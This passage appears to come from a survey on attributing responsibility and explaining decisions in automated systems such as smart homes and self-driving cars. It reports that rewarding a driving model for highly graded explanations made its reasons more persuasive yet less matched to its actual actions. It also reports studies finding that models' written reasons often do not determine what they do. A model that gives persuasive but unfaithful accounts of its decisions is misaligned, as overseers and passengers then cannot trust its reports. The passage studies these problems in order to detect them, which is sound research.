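- **Nullity.** A player who never makes a difference gets nothing.
- **Linearity.** The shares of two losses combined are the sums of the shares of each.

Linearity needs a substitute when g can only be 0 or 1, because the sum of two such functions can be 2. According to *Importance in systems with interval decisions* (2018), an axiom called transfer takes its place. For any two outcomes, a player's share for preventing both plus its share for preventing at least one must equal the sum of its shares for preventing each.

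The axioms make the Shapley value unique but don't prove that it suits a single incident. *FunnelAudit* (2026) compared the measures on incidents in recommender systems, the software that selects products or videos for users. When the question was why an item had been included, the component with the highest Shapley score was also among those responsible under the smallest-change method in 96 to 100 per cent of incidents. The two can disagree because the Shapley average also covers situations in which the incident has already disappeared. This cannot happen in the house, where no further change of this kind reopens the window. It could happen with the simulated car, where removing one obstacle prevented the crash and removing another brought it back.

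### Looking back and looking ahead

On a cloudy day with expensive electricity, S keeps the blinds closed, T switches the air conditioner off, and the room reaches 29 degrees, so V opens the window. *Backward responsibility*, which an insurer needs to know, concerns which components contributed to this outcome in this run. V and T could each have kept the window shut alone, so each gets 1/2 and S gets nothing. *Forward responsibility*, which helps a designer decide where to put a safeguard, concerns which components have the power to prevent or force an outcome across all possible runs. T cannot guarantee a shut window by itself, because the sun may come out and S may open the blinds. If V always follows its rule when it is on, the forward shares are therefore 2/3 for V and 1/6 each for S and T.

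*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (Baier, Funke and Majumdar, 2021) models such situations as a game tree in which players take turns and may not know what the others have done. It first determines which groups are responsible, then uses the Shapley value to divide responsibility among their members. A group is forward responsible if it has a plan that avoids the outcome whatever the others do. It is *strategically* backward responsible if, at some point in the actual run, it could still have ensured that the outcome was avoided and knew enough to do so. It is *causally* backward responsible if it could have avoided the outcome by acting differently while the others kept to their plans. This matches the but-for test, applied to groups. In each case, no smaller group may meet the condition.

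One example shows how much responsibility depends on knowledge. Three victims of a car accident need first aid, and four bystanders arrive one after another, each able to help one victim. The first and third help, the second and fourth do not, and one victim dies. Looking ahead, each bystander has a 1/4 share of the responsibility, since any three could have saved everyone. Strategically, the fourth has all of it, because only she could be certain that a life depended on her, and the second has none, although she also walked past. Applied to machines, this rule assigns all the responsibility to the last player able to act, which in a partly automated car is often the human driver.

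The causal version gives an odd result for the day when T switched the air conditioner off only after the sun had opened the window. The window would have opened unless both S and T had acted differently, so T gets 1/6, the same as S. Chockler and Halpern's degree for T is 0, because T was not a cause. Baier and colleagues extend their case for treating Suzy and Billy alike to two assassins who shoot at the same moment, unaware of each other. Both would be morally and legally responsible, whichever bullet arrived first. This argument is convincing for two people who both meant to kill, but less so for an air conditioner that had no effect on the window until after it was open.

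In *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games* (2023), a player brings about an outcome if they could guarantee it from the start, kept that ability throughout, and removed the last chance of a different outcome. This definition would suit a maker accused of arranging an outcome on purpose, as in the diesel affair.

### From game trees to large models

Engineers usually describe a system by its states and possible moves rather than as a tree. Baier, van den Bossche and colleagues adapted the method to such models with a procedure they call "engraving". For each group of states, the software restricts the other states on the failed run to the moves taken in that run, then calculates whether the group can still avoid the failure.

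One example is a railway with three switches. The train passed switches 1 and 2 and ended up on an unfinished line. Switch 1 could have sent it to switch 3 instead, but nobody observed what switch 3 would have done. Under the optimistic assumption that switch 3 would have prevented the failure, switches 1 and 2 each get 1/2 of the responsibility. Under the pessimistic assumption that it would not have, switch 2 gets 2/3 and the others get 1/6 each, although the train never reached switch 3. The optimistic version is easy to compute, because every state that could have avoided the failure on its own gets an equal share. In the pessimistic version, even deciding whether a state's share is above zero is NP-complete, and computing the share is at least as hard as counting all solutions to such a problem.

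Grouping states into components makes responsibility easier to compute. Baier, Klüppelholz and Lehmann (2024) found in *Responsibility in Actor-Based Systems* that computing time grew exponentially with the number of components but only linearly with the number of states. With seven components, they could analyse models of 500,000 states. Trying every group of components becomes impractical above about 30 components, which form about a billion groups.

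The 2025 work by Baier, Klatt and colleagues overcomes this limit when few components matter. Their program starts with all components in one block and splits only blocks that can change the result, until each of these contains a single component. They tried it on a model of a medical laboratory with ten centrifuges, 1.7 million states and 53 players. The laboratory sometimes reported too many clean samples. In under 30 seconds, the program assigned half the responsibility to Centrifuge 5 and half to the scheduler, the part of the model that decides which component moves next. The centrifuge's code contained "≤" where it should have had "=", so it could stop an analysis early. The scheduler shared responsibility because it could have kept samples away from that centrifuge. This result would help an engineer locate the bug, but nobody would hold the scheduler's programmer liable for half the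 damage.

These tools do not account for random events. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) assigns responsibility to individual players in systems with such events, whereas earlier work at CPEC divided it among a model's numerical parameters.

### How the shares change with the model

Computing a share requires a definition of "acting differently". So far, it has meant closed blinds, an air conditioner at full power and a window controller that does nothing. Suppose the reasonable alternatives were half-open blinds, which add 1.5 degrees, and an air conditioner at half power, which adds 2. The room would still reach 28.5 degrees and the window would open, so S and T could not have prevented it and V bears all the responsibility. If instead V's contract obliges it to open the window above 27 degrees, doing nothing is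 no longer an acceptable alternative, and S and T each bear half.

*Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events* measures risk against a chosen "safe baseline", which makes the choice visible but does not justify it. In their survey, Baier and colleagues observe that continuously varying parameters may have no natural zero, and they compare two settings that the analyst specifies.

The shares also depend on how a product is divided into components. S's maker might insist on treating V as a temperature sensor and a motor. Both are needed to open the window, so either could have kept it shut. S now changes the result only in the two of 24 orders that begin with T and then S, so its share falls to 1/12. T's share also falls to 1/12, and the sensor and the motor get 5/12 each. V's maker can respond by splitting T into a price receiver and a switch, since T needs both to turn the air conditioner off.

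| Assumption | V in total | S | T in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Alternatives are half-open blinds and half power | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| V must open above 27 degrees | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| V counts as a sensor and a motor | 5/6 | 1/12 | 1/12 |
| T counts as a receiver and a switch | 7/12 | 1/4 | 1/6 |

The house behaves the same way in all five rows. In an even more extreme example from Baier, Klatt and colleagues, two states have shares of 1/2 and 1/4 when counted separately but a share of 0 when counted as one block.

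The Owen value is a possible remedy. It divides responsibility among the makers first and then among each maker's parts, so V gets 2/3 however many parts it has. But *Dimensions of Power* (2026) proves that the Owen value violates symmetry. If a fourth firm supplied the power adapter for V's motor, the adapter would get 5/12 and V's sensor and motor only 5/24 each, even though the window needs all three to open.

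Real models show the same sensitivity. In the actor-based study's model of three generals trying to coordinate an attack, the scheduler bore all the responsibility. When the researchers changed the model so that each general decided before sending the message, the scheduler's share dropped to 8 per cent. They call the component-based values "very sensitive to the specific modelling details". This is tolerable for debugging, because an engineer can try several models and inspect the code. Firms would need to settle the causal model, the alternatives and the list of components before a dispute, ideally in the contracts under which their products work together.

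### Duty, knowledge and control

The Shapley formula does not represent duties. V gets 2/3 whether its manual doesn't mention empty houses or guarantees that V will never open a window in one, unless the analyst changes the permitted alternatives. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions and alternative actions, though they consider both necessary for moral questions. Baier, van den Bossche and colleagues also exclude moral considerations.

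The formula also doesn't account for practical control. The owner could have switched V off before she left. If she is counted as a fourth player, her share is 5/12, the same as V's, even if nobody had told her that the devices could interact.

Chockler and Halpern offer a measure that includes knowledge, the *degree of blame*. It is the average degree of responsibility over all the situations an agent considered possible before acting, weighted by their probability. Suppose T's maker believed that 80 per cent of its customers had no automatic window, 10 per cent had one and would keep the blinds closed at such times, and 10 per cent had one and would have the blinds open. T's degree of responsibility in these three situations is 0, 1 and 1/2, so the degree of blame is 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 1/2 = 0.15. If market research would have shown that half the customers had automatic windows, split equally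 between the two cases, the degree of blame based on those proportions would be 0.375. Lawyers would argue about which beliefs to use, since courts may consider what a firm should have known.

There is some evidence that the simpler measure matches people's intuitions. Tim Miller's survey *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which people judged how responsible each member of a group was for the result of a counting game. Chockler and Halpern's model predicted their judgements better than a simple but-for test did. A measure that matches intuition is easier to explain, but it may still be unfair to a manufacturer.

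### Who has to answer for the outcome

Accountability means that somebody has to explain what happened and face the consequences, and a causal share does not determine who that is. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described one obstacle, which she calls the problem of "many hands", in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). When many people and firms build a system, it can cause harm even though no single contribution seems bad enough to make its author answerable. The Shapley value can divide such harm into sixths, but three firms with a share each may still all refuse to explain the combination. To meet Nissenbaum's concern, a designer would have to name who answers for each component, for each connection between components and for the whole system, and document the care taken in testing. In the house, nobody is named for the whole system because nobody sold the combination.

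Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that people can be responsible only for what they can foresee and control, and that the makers of a learning machine can no longer foresee or control what it does once it has learned from its surroundings. If V had learned a threshold of 28.4 degrees, for example, T's share for the noon run would rise from 1/6 to 1/2, although neither maker chose that threshold.

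The gap is narrower than Matthias suggests if the designer limits what the machine can learn. A maker that restricts the threshold to between 25 and 30 degrees can test the whole range before selling the product, and can reasonably answer for any value within it. The designer would also have to make the machine save each learned value with its date, and give someone a way to inspect and reset it. A maker cannot test the whole range for a system with millions of learned values, so Matthias's argument is much harder to answer in that case.

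Severin Kacianka and Alexander Pretschner start from the causal model instead. In *Designing Accountable Systems* (2021), they translate definitions of accountability into structural equations that include the actions of people as well as machines. This work goes back to *Expressing Accountability Patterns using Structural Causal Models* (2020). An agent can be accountable for an outcome only if the model has a path from the agent's action to that outcome. Where a path exists, the system should record the data needed to check whether the agent is accountable. A designer would therefore have to provide a causal model with people in it and a record of the actions along each path.

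This is the most practical of the three accounts, because an engineer can check the model before the product goes on sale. But no automatic procedure translates a definition of accountability into a model, and an agent is wrongly cleared if the model omits a path. If V's maker drew the model from the messages between devices, the model would leave out the air in the room and so have no path from the blinds to the window. S's maker would then owe the owner no explanation, and S would not even have to keep a log.

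## When the decision comes from a neural network

Suppose V's maker replaces the 27-degree rule with a neural network, a program that computes its output using many numbers learned from examples. The network receives the temperature, the humidity, the carbon dioxide level and the time of day, and V opens the window if the output exceeds 0.5. At noon the output is 0.91. The recorder has kept the four readings and every learned number, so an engineer can repeat the calculation and get 0.91 again. But even a small network with two layers of 64 units needs about 4,400 multiplications, and none of them corresponds to a reason such as "the room was above 27 degrees".

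Even with a complete trace, the owner still doesn't know why the system made its decision. The designer can replace the network with something readable, study the network's behavior from outside, add rules that override it, or train it to output reasons for its decisions.

### A readable controller instead

A *decision tree* is a set of yes-or-no questions that lead to an action. V's old rule is a tree with a single question. The path from the first question to the action is the reason for the action, and anyone who can read the questions can check it.

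The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that designers should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes afterwards. Such an explanation is usually a second, simpler model, and it must sometimes disagree with the original, since otherwise it could replace the original. If the two agree in 90 per cent of cases, the explanation is wrong in the other 10 per cent, and the reader cannot tell which cases those are. Rudin also disputes that readable models are generally less accurate, at least where the inputs are already meaningful, as temperature is.

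Control engineers can test part of this argument. They often start from a table, computed by software from a model, that gives an action for every state. Such tables are as unreadable as neural networks. *dtControl 2.0* (2021) mentions one with 300,000 lines that takes up 418 MB. In *dtControl* (2020), Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues found decision trees with fewer than ten questions for five of ten control problems.

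Trees become much smaller if the designer accepts a slight loss of performance. *dtControl2+ε* (Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot on a hillside that must reach a repair site without hitting obstacles, and slides south on 10 per cent of its moves. A tree that reproduces the best controller exactly has 33 nodes, counting questions and actions. Leaving out states that the robot never reaches, or where its choice makes no difference, reduces the tree to 21 nodes without reducing performance. If the probability of success may fall by 0.001, five nodes are enough. The robot then goes up to the top edge, right to the border, and down. A model checker recalculates the probability before the tool accepts a tree, so the loss cannot exceed the limit.

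Kinská and colleagues count a tree of up to 15 nodes as explainable. Their tool produced such a tree for 15 of 38 test problems with no loss allowed, for 28 with a loss of up to one in a million, and for 30 with a loss of up to 0.01. Numerical trouble with some problems at zero loss may account for part of the first increase. Almost all the gain in readability was therefore available at one in a million, without allowing a loss of 0.01, which would be unacceptable if it meant one more collision in every hundred crossings of a junction.

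The method needs a mathematical model with a finite number of states, and its guarantee covers only that model. When the action given by a tree is unavailable, the controller picks another at random, which someone assessing a car would want to know. The tree also doesn't show why its actions are good. For example, the robot's five-node tree doesn't show that climbing risks a slide into an obstacle.

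The biggest limitation is that a tree needs inputs a reader can understand. The robot's tree uses coordinates, but a car has cameras, and a question about one of two million pixels means nothing to a reader. In practice, a neural network first has to turn the pictures into objects and positions. A designer can also train a tree to imitate a network, but Kinská and colleagues left such methods out of their comparison because they don't let the designer control the loss.

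### Studying the network from outside

*Attribution methods* keep the network and give each input a number for its contribution to the output. For a picture, the result is often a heat map. One can test such numbers by changing the inputs and comparing the predicted change in the output with the real one. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) sets out a common measure of the error, called *infidelity*:

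infidelity = average over I of (φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²

Here x is the input, s the network's output, I a change to the input, and φ the list of attributions.

Suppose V's network has learned to open the window when the room is hot or the air is stale, and at noon both are true. The output is 1, and it stays at 1 if either problem is removed but drops to 0 if both are. An attribution of 1/2 to each problem predicts drops of 1/2, 1/2 and 1 for these three changes, so its infidelity is (1/4 + 1/4 + 0)/3 = 1/6. Even the best attribution, 1/3 to each, has an infidelity of 1/9, because no pair of numbers can express that either problem was enough. The score also depends on which changes the tester chooses. Someone who only removed both problems together would find 1/2 each to be perfect.

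People tend to judge a heat map by whether it highlights what they would have looked at. In experiments with image classifiers, *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) found that more plausible attributions were not reliably more faithful to the network. A faithful attribution may reveal that the network uses the wrong evidence, such as a crossing's stripes for a "pedestrian" label, which helps an engineer but would alarm a passenger.

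In a control loop, each output also changes the next input, as when steering changes what the camera records. If a car making ten decisions a second drifts into a kerb over three seconds, an engineer gets thirty heat maps, and each may look reasonable.

Testing the *policy*, the network's whole way of choosing actions, avoids this problem because the tester runs the full loop from many starting points. However, a crash does not prove a fault, since in some situations no driver could avoid a crash. Comparing situations can help reveal faults. Any route that is free on a crowded track is also free after someone removes obstacles, so a car that copes with the crowded track should cope with the emptier one. One of the simulated crashes that Yaacov and colleagues studied violates this expectation, which points to a fault in the policy. The engineer still has to find out what the fault is.

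The same kind of comparison can answer the owner's question. An engineer can feed the network gradually cooler readings until it would keep the window shut, much as an observer could narrow down V's old threshold. The temperature found this way applies only to that humidity, air quality and time of day, so it may be different in the evening.

### Rules that override the network

A designer can also let the network decide and have a simple program check each decision. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) mentions two such checks. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety is a set of formulas for safe distances and speeds. Other monitors compare the network's planned path with the predicted movements of nearby vehicles and hand control to a fallback controller if there is a hazard.

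For example, a car travels at 15 metres per second, needs half a second to react and can brake at 6 metres per second squared. It covers 15 × 0.5 = 7.5 metres before braking and 15²/(2 × 6) = 18.75 metres while braking, 26.25 metres in all. A log entry might read:

> obstacle 25.0 m ahead; needed to stop: 26.3 m; network's command: keep speed; override: brake

An insurer can follow this log entry and check the arithmetic. The entry explains why the car braked, but not why the network's output was to keep going, and when the rule does not intervene there is no explanation. The distance may also come from another neural network. If that network misses the obstacle, the logged calculation will look sound but will wrongly assume that the road is empty.

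Overrides can also do harm. A rule against opening the window in an empty house would have saved the owner's floor, but it would also keep smoke in. A very cautious rule brings back the false alarms that Uber feared. The designer must also decide which system has priority, a decision Uber and Volvo avoided by switching off Volvo's emergency brake.

### Models that write out their reasons

Some recent driving models produce a written reason along with a planned path. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes an NVIDIA model that generates a short text, for example about slowing down for a red light, and then a path for roughly the next six seconds. NVIDIA trained it on 700,000 video segments, each labeled with a driving decision and its causes. Annotators could cite only causes visible in the two seconds before the decision, so that they would not use hindsight.

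Generating the text takes 70 of the 99 milliseconds that the model needs for each decision, and a car at 15 metres per second travels about a metre in 70 milliseconds. The text can be worth this delay even if nobody reads it, because the car left the road in 11 per cent of 75 difficult simulated scenes, compared with 17 per cent for a version without written reasons.

NVIDIA's software checks whether the model's explanation matches the car's path. It translates the path into simple actions such as "steer left" or "gentle decelerate", extracts the intended action from the text, and gives 1 point if both speed and steering match and 0 otherwise. A small version of the model averaged 0.62. NVIDIA then rewarded it for reasons that another AI model graded highly. The explanations became more convincing, with the average grade rising from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but they matched the car's actions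 less often, and the agreement score fell to 0.53. Adding a reward for agreement raised the score to 0.85, although part of that gain may be specific to the matching rules, because NVIDIA used them for both the reward and the test.

Yu and colleagues checked 150 outputs of the later Alpamayo 1.5 by hand. A third of the texts were unreliable, mostly because they cited something the pictures did not support, such as a car ahead that was actually in the next lane. Of the 100 reliable texts, 26 did not match the path, so only 74 of the 150 outputs combined a sound reason with a matching action. The researchers selected scenes for variety, so these figures are not estimates for everyday driving. Texts about lane changes, which passengers are more likely to want explained, were reliable in only 16 of 42 cases, compared with 40 of 52 for texts about following another car.

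A mismatch is a useful warning. Seven of the 26 mismatched paths were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 matching ones. A run-time monitor can look for mismatches, though the monitors that Yu and colleagues built often raised false alarms.

### Whether the text reflects what drove the decision

A reason can match the action without having influenced it. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) calls a text *faithful* if it reflects the process that produced the action, and considers agreement between text and action necessary but not sufficient for this. The network could choose a path directly from the images and also generate a sentence that fits it. This is easy in some models because they derive the text and the path separately from the same visual features, according to *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026). In Alpamayo, the path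 planner uses the text, but according to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), it also has access to the processed images and the car's recent motion.

An experimenter can test whether the text affects the path by changing the text while keeping the pictures the same. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) did this with four models in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They deleted the text or changed its meaning, for instance from "nudge left" to "nudge right", and subtracted the effect of a paraphrase that kept the meaning. The table gives the remaining shift in the path as a percentage of the shift caused by blanking the cameras. The last column shows how often the path ended on the side given in the text when the text was unedited.

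| Model | Text deleted | Meaning changed | Path ends on the stated side |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 19% | 0.5–8% | 187 of 202 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 7% | 2–15% | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | under 1% | 14–19% | 71 of 155 |

AutoVLA's text predicts very well where the car will go, but changing the text's meaning has little effect on the car's path. Alpamayo-1.5's text has more influence, but it predicts which side the car will go to no better than chance. An assessor who measured only how well the text and the driving agree would wrongly rank AutoVLA as more faithful.

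The last column may make the Alpamayo models look worse than they are. Manalu and colleagues judged which side the car moved to by where its path ended, but on a road that bends left, a car that moves slightly right within its lane still ends up on the left. Yu and colleagues' monitors became more accurate when given the car's position relative to the lane, which supports this suspicion.

Nguyen, Guo and colleagues at Uber (2026) found a similar split in a simulator. *VLADriveBench* reports that the texts of a model called ORION matched its actions best overall. However, ORION's planner does not use the reasons given in the text. One of these texts, inserted on an empty road, shortened the distance that ORION planned to cover in three seconds by 0.44 metres. The same words in random order shortened it by 0.43 metres, and the single word "depicts" repeated endlessly shortened it by 0.85 metres.

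Alpamayo 1.5 did respond to the meaning of the text. A false text about a car ahead shortened the distance it planned to travel in two seconds by 0.39 metres on average. When the researchers inserted that text at every step and let the simulation run, the car was 20 metres behind after 5.9 seconds. A test of single decisions would have greatly understated the effect. But Alpamayo had never been trained on this simulator's graphics, which probably made it rely less on the pictures, so Nguyen and colleagues treat the size of the effect as an upper bound.

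In *CausalDriveBench*, by contrast, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) gave Alpamayo-1.5 contradictory reasons for one real street scene, and its path did not change. One scene is weak evidence, but both results would make sense if the text influenced the decision mainly when the images did not settle it. The text's faithfulness would then vary from moment to moment, and no single score could establish it.

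Follow-up questions are another weakness. Chembu and colleagues asked 13 models what caused a car's behaviour and what would have happened otherwise. Alpamayo-1.5 answered 37 per cent correctly, compared with 71 per cent for the general model it is based on and 46 per cent for guessing. Answers in an unusable format counted as wrong, which may exaggerate the gap. Across all the models, how well a model answered these questions was unrelated to how accurately it planned paths.

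Changes in the explanation can still be informative. *Lost in Fog* (2026) disturbed Alpamayo R1's sensor data and found that the path shifted by an average of 21.8 metres when the explanation changed and 4.1 metres when it stayed the same. But darkness changed 39 per cent of the explanations while adding only 5 centimetres to the average error. A changed explanation is therefore a reason to check the car, but it doesn't prove that the driving has changed.

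Foutter and colleagues tried to train faithfulness directly by rewarding a model when the scene, justification, decision and path were consistent with one another. The model's faithfulness score was 4 per cent higher than with training for agreement alone, and the model responded 1.6 times as strongly to unusual altered scenes. They acknowledge that a model can still pass every consistency check while choosing its path by some other process.

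The intervention test would also work on a language model that ran the house. An engineer could keep the temperature reading at 32 degrees and replace the model's written reason, "the room is too hot", with "rain is coming, so keep the window shut". If the window opened anyway, the written reason did not determine the decision. The delay that matters in a car would be harmless in a house. If one model controlled the blinds, air conditioner and window, its explanation could also cover all three, which is impossible for the separate controllers, but the owner would need the test to know whether to believe the explanation.

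### Matching the method to the question

| Reader and explanandum | Suitable method | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Resident: why the window opened | Decision tree | A few meaningful inputs, such as temperature |
| Passenger: what the car is about to do, and why | Written reason | A monitor compares it with the path and the sensor data, and withholds it if they conflict |
| Engineer: what misled the network | Attribution, then policy tests | She can rerun the exact version of the network |
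| Insurer: why the car braked suddenly | Log of the override | The record includes the distances and the network's own command |
| Court: whether a different decision would have prevented the crash | Rerun of the whole loop with the stored network | The simulator first reproduces the recorded crash |

A court may also receive the text that the car displayed before the crash. That text is good evidence of what the passenger was told, but it only counts as evidence of why the car acted if someone has rerun the same situation with the text changed and found that the car acted differently.

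## Presenting explanations and checking that they help

A program that has analysed the noon run can output that V = 1 is a cause of the open window, and that S = 1 and T = 1 together are another. This is correct, but the owner cannot do anything with it. Somebody has to decide what to include in an explanation for her, and then test whether it helps her.

### One cause, three readers

| Reader | Text | Left out |
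|---|---|---|
| Resident | The window opened because the room was above 27 degrees. The open blinds alone would have made it that warm, and so would switching off the air conditioner. To keep the window shut on a day like this, close the blinds and leave the air conditioner on. | Readings, clock errors, software versions, and the option of switching off the window controller |
| Repair engineer | 12:00 blinds open (sun), air conditioner off (41 cents, limit 35). Room 25.0 °C at 12:00, 26.3 at 12:05, 27.4 at 12:10. Window opens above 27.0. Model: 28 with blinds only, 29 with air conditioner off only, 32 with both. All devices followed their rules. | Advice to the resident, and what the makers had promised her |
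| Investigator | The window would have opened without the blind controller's action, and without the air-conditioner controller's, but not without both. It would have stayed shut without the window controller. These findings depend on the attached model of the room. | Advice, and any division of responsibility into shares |

The explanation does not suggest switching off the window controller. That would have worked, but it is a poor remedy because the resident bought the controller to air the house. The investigator leaves out shares of responsibility because the makers have not agreed on how to calculate them.

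Omissions can also mislead. "The window opened because the air conditioner was off" gives only half of a cause. A resident who believed it would leave the air conditioner running next time, but the sun alone would make the window open again. The maker of the blind controller has a motive to give this incomplete explanation.

### Answers to "why" and "why not"

Experiments on such messages began well before perspicuous computing. Lim, Dey and Avrahami (2009) studied context-aware systems, which, like the house, react to what they sense. They showed more than 200 people examples of a system's behaviour with different kinds of explanation, then tested their understanding. People who were told why the system had done something understood it better and trusted it more. Those who were told why it had *not* done something else understood it less well but still performed adequately.

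The house example suggests a possible reason for the difference. The answer to "Why did the window open?" is V's rule. The answer to "Why didn't the air conditioner cool the room?" is the electricity price, which explains one condition of T's rule but doesn't explain V's rule. A "why not" answer can therefore settle someone's question and still leave her with a patchy understanding of the whole system.

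Vermeulen (2009) applied both kinds of question to ubiquitous computing, the field of computers built into everyday surroundings, and reported from initial experiments that they were easy to use. But people don't always want the answers. *Are Explanations Always Important?*, an interview study with 21 people about low-cost intelligent products already on the market, reports that people could often understand a system without an explanation and tended to think that viewing one wasn't worth the effort. For example, a resident who has worked out that the window opens on hot days may not want to read an explanation of it.

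### What passengers gain

Researchers have done much of the recent work in cars, where they usually measure how passengers feel. Hamid and colleagues, for instance, asked passengers to rate how useful an announcement was for understanding an event. Such a rating measures whether passengers feel they understand, and a wrong explanation can also give them that feeling.

Kim, Yeo and colleagues (2023), in *What and When to Explain?*, used mixed reality to show passengers on real roads what their car had perceived, what it was attending to, or both. The displays appeared either constantly or only in risky situations. Showing what the car had perceived improved passengers' trust, sense of safety and awareness of the situation without adding mental effort, even though the display gave no causes. Showing a passenger the pedestrian the car has detected may therefore reassure her as well as a reason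 would, but it would not help her predict what the car will do when the pedestrian steps back.

Predicting when passengers want an explanation is a separate problem. In *TimelyTale* (Kim, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), passengers rode on public roads in a car that seemed to drive itself but had a hidden human driver. The researchers recorded when passengers wanted an explanation, along with data on the surroundings, the car and the passengers' bodies. The car's motion and the passengers' physiological signals were the most useful for predicting when they wanted one.

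They also argue that an explanation should bring trust into line with what the car can do, not simply raise it. *Look Who's Talking Now* (2019) reviewed earlier driving experiments and noted that explanations do not reliably raise trust. That result is hard to interpret without knowing how well the cars drove, because a successful explanation should lower trust in a car that drives badly.

### When the explanation is wrong

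*What Did My Car Say?* (2024) isolated the effect of false explanations by keeping the driving the same. In an online experiment, 232 people, mostly young, watched short videos of a simulated car that always drove correctly. Each person saw nine scenes in three versions. In one scene, the car braked for a pedestrian. One version explained this accurately, another correctly announced the braking but gave a cyclist as the reason, and the third falsely announced a merge to the right because of a cyclist. The table gives average ratings from 0 to 10, except in the last row.

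| | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 6.4 | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| Comfort in relying on the car | 4.6 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| Confidence in its driving | 5.2 | 3.7 | 2.8 |
| Would rely on the car rather than take control | 37% | 24% | 16% |

Confidence in the driving fell by almost half across the table, although the driving never changed. This surprised the researchers, but it is partly sensible. A car that reports a cyclist where there is a pedestrian may have a faulty camera system, so viewers have good reason to wonder what else it gets wrong. Among the announcements in the last column, those that would have led to an accident if carried out lowered confidence by roughly another half a point.

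Viewers could catch these errors because they could see the pedestrian. The same paper cites an earlier study in which non-experts tended to miss wrong explanations and believe the system. The house is more like the earlier study, since a resident who comes home at six did not see how bright the sun was at noon. A false message about the blinds would probably not reduce the resident's trust in the maker.

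A manufacturer might make explanations vague to avoid visible errors. *A transparency paradox?* (Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 39 people, who each took three rides of about four minutes in a virtual-reality simulator. On one ride, the car used only broad terms such as "vehicle" and "road user", which hid every mistake in its perception. On the other two, it used specific terms, and mistakes such as calling a car a van appeared in 1 of 22 explanations on one ride and 12 of 24 on the other. None of the mistakes affected the driving.

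Vague explanations brought no benefit over nearly accurate ones. On both rides, perceived safety averaged 4.9 out of 7 and anxiety averaged 2.8. On the ride where half the explanations were wrong, perceived safety fell to 3.9 and anxiety rose to 3.9. Compared with that ride, perceived safety was 1.03 points higher on the vague ride and 1.07 points higher on the nearly accurate one, but only the second difference was statistically significant. Omeiza and colleagues conclude that vague explanations did not make passengers feel safer, but their data support this only for a car that makes few mistakes. The experiment had 39 participants, too few to rule out that vague explanations would reassure passengers in a car with poor perception, where a manufacturer would be most tempted to use them.

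### When a driver has to take over

Wiehr, Hirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Why Do I Have to Take Over Control?*, a study from Saarbrücken and Dresden, compared ways of alerting drivers who have to take the wheel. The 23 drivers played a number game on a tablet while a simulated car approached roadworks. In every version, a beep 15 seconds before the critical point told them to take over. Some versions added a warning 15 seconds before the beep, an explanation, or both. Drivers preferred advance notice and spoken explanations to the beep alone.

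Their example explanation, which describes an erratic red car whose driver may be ill or drunk, is 35 words long and takes 14 seconds to speak at 150 words a minute. If it starts only after the beep, a driver who listens to the end has about one second left. In the version with both additions, the explanation came before the beep, so the driver could know the reason before she had to act.

Many handovers are much shorter. Wiehr and colleagues cite a review of 25 studies of urgent takeovers, in which drivers had 6.4 seconds on average and took 3.0 seconds to react, leaving enough time for about eight words. A fast reaction is also a poor measure of whether a warning worked. In one experiment they cite, drivers who had five seconds instead of seven reacted faster but took over less well. In another, drivers needed about 40 seconds to regain stable control.

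Sometimes the car gives no warning because it has not detected the danger. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, studied such "silent failures" with 48 drivers in a simulator. A display projected onto the road ahead showed the car's planned path, boxes around the objects it had detected, both, or nothing. Each driver faced six hazards that the car failed to handle. The only clue from the display was, for example, that a pedestrian had no box around him or that the planned path ran straight through him.

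The boxes improved drivers' awareness of the situation the most, while the planned path increased their trust the most. The statistical analysis suggests that the displays improved takeovers by improving awareness. This is tentative, because only 12 drivers used each display and they rated their own awareness. Still, a manufacturer that chose its display by trust ratings would have picked the path, and it is doubtful that greater trust helps when the car is about to hit someone.

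Wang's dissertation, *Designing Explainable In-vehicle Interfaces for Conditionally Automated Driving*, reports a simulator study in which 39 drivers preferred to receive more information, although it may have delayed their response to hazards. *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (2024) cites similar evidence that a steady flow of explanations can overload drivers of partly automated cars. It recommends alerting drivers only at certain moments, such as when a sensor fails or conditions change substantially.

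### Four conditions for effective oversight

Some people supervise automated systems as a job, including the remote staff who answer requests from robotaxis. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the main purpose of this work to be reducing risk. They argue that a person does it effectively if and only if she meets four conditions:

- **Causal power.** She can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that doesn't work gives her none.
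- **Epistemic access.** She knows enough about the situation, including which risk is imminent and what would avert it.
- **Self-control.** She can decide on any available course of action and follow it through, which requires her to stay attentive.
- **Fitting intentions.** She wants to reduce the risks, while giving other people's interests suitable weight.

According to Sterz and colleagues, a person who has causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for the outcome. A firm therefore cannot make an employee responsible merely by putting her in front of a screen.

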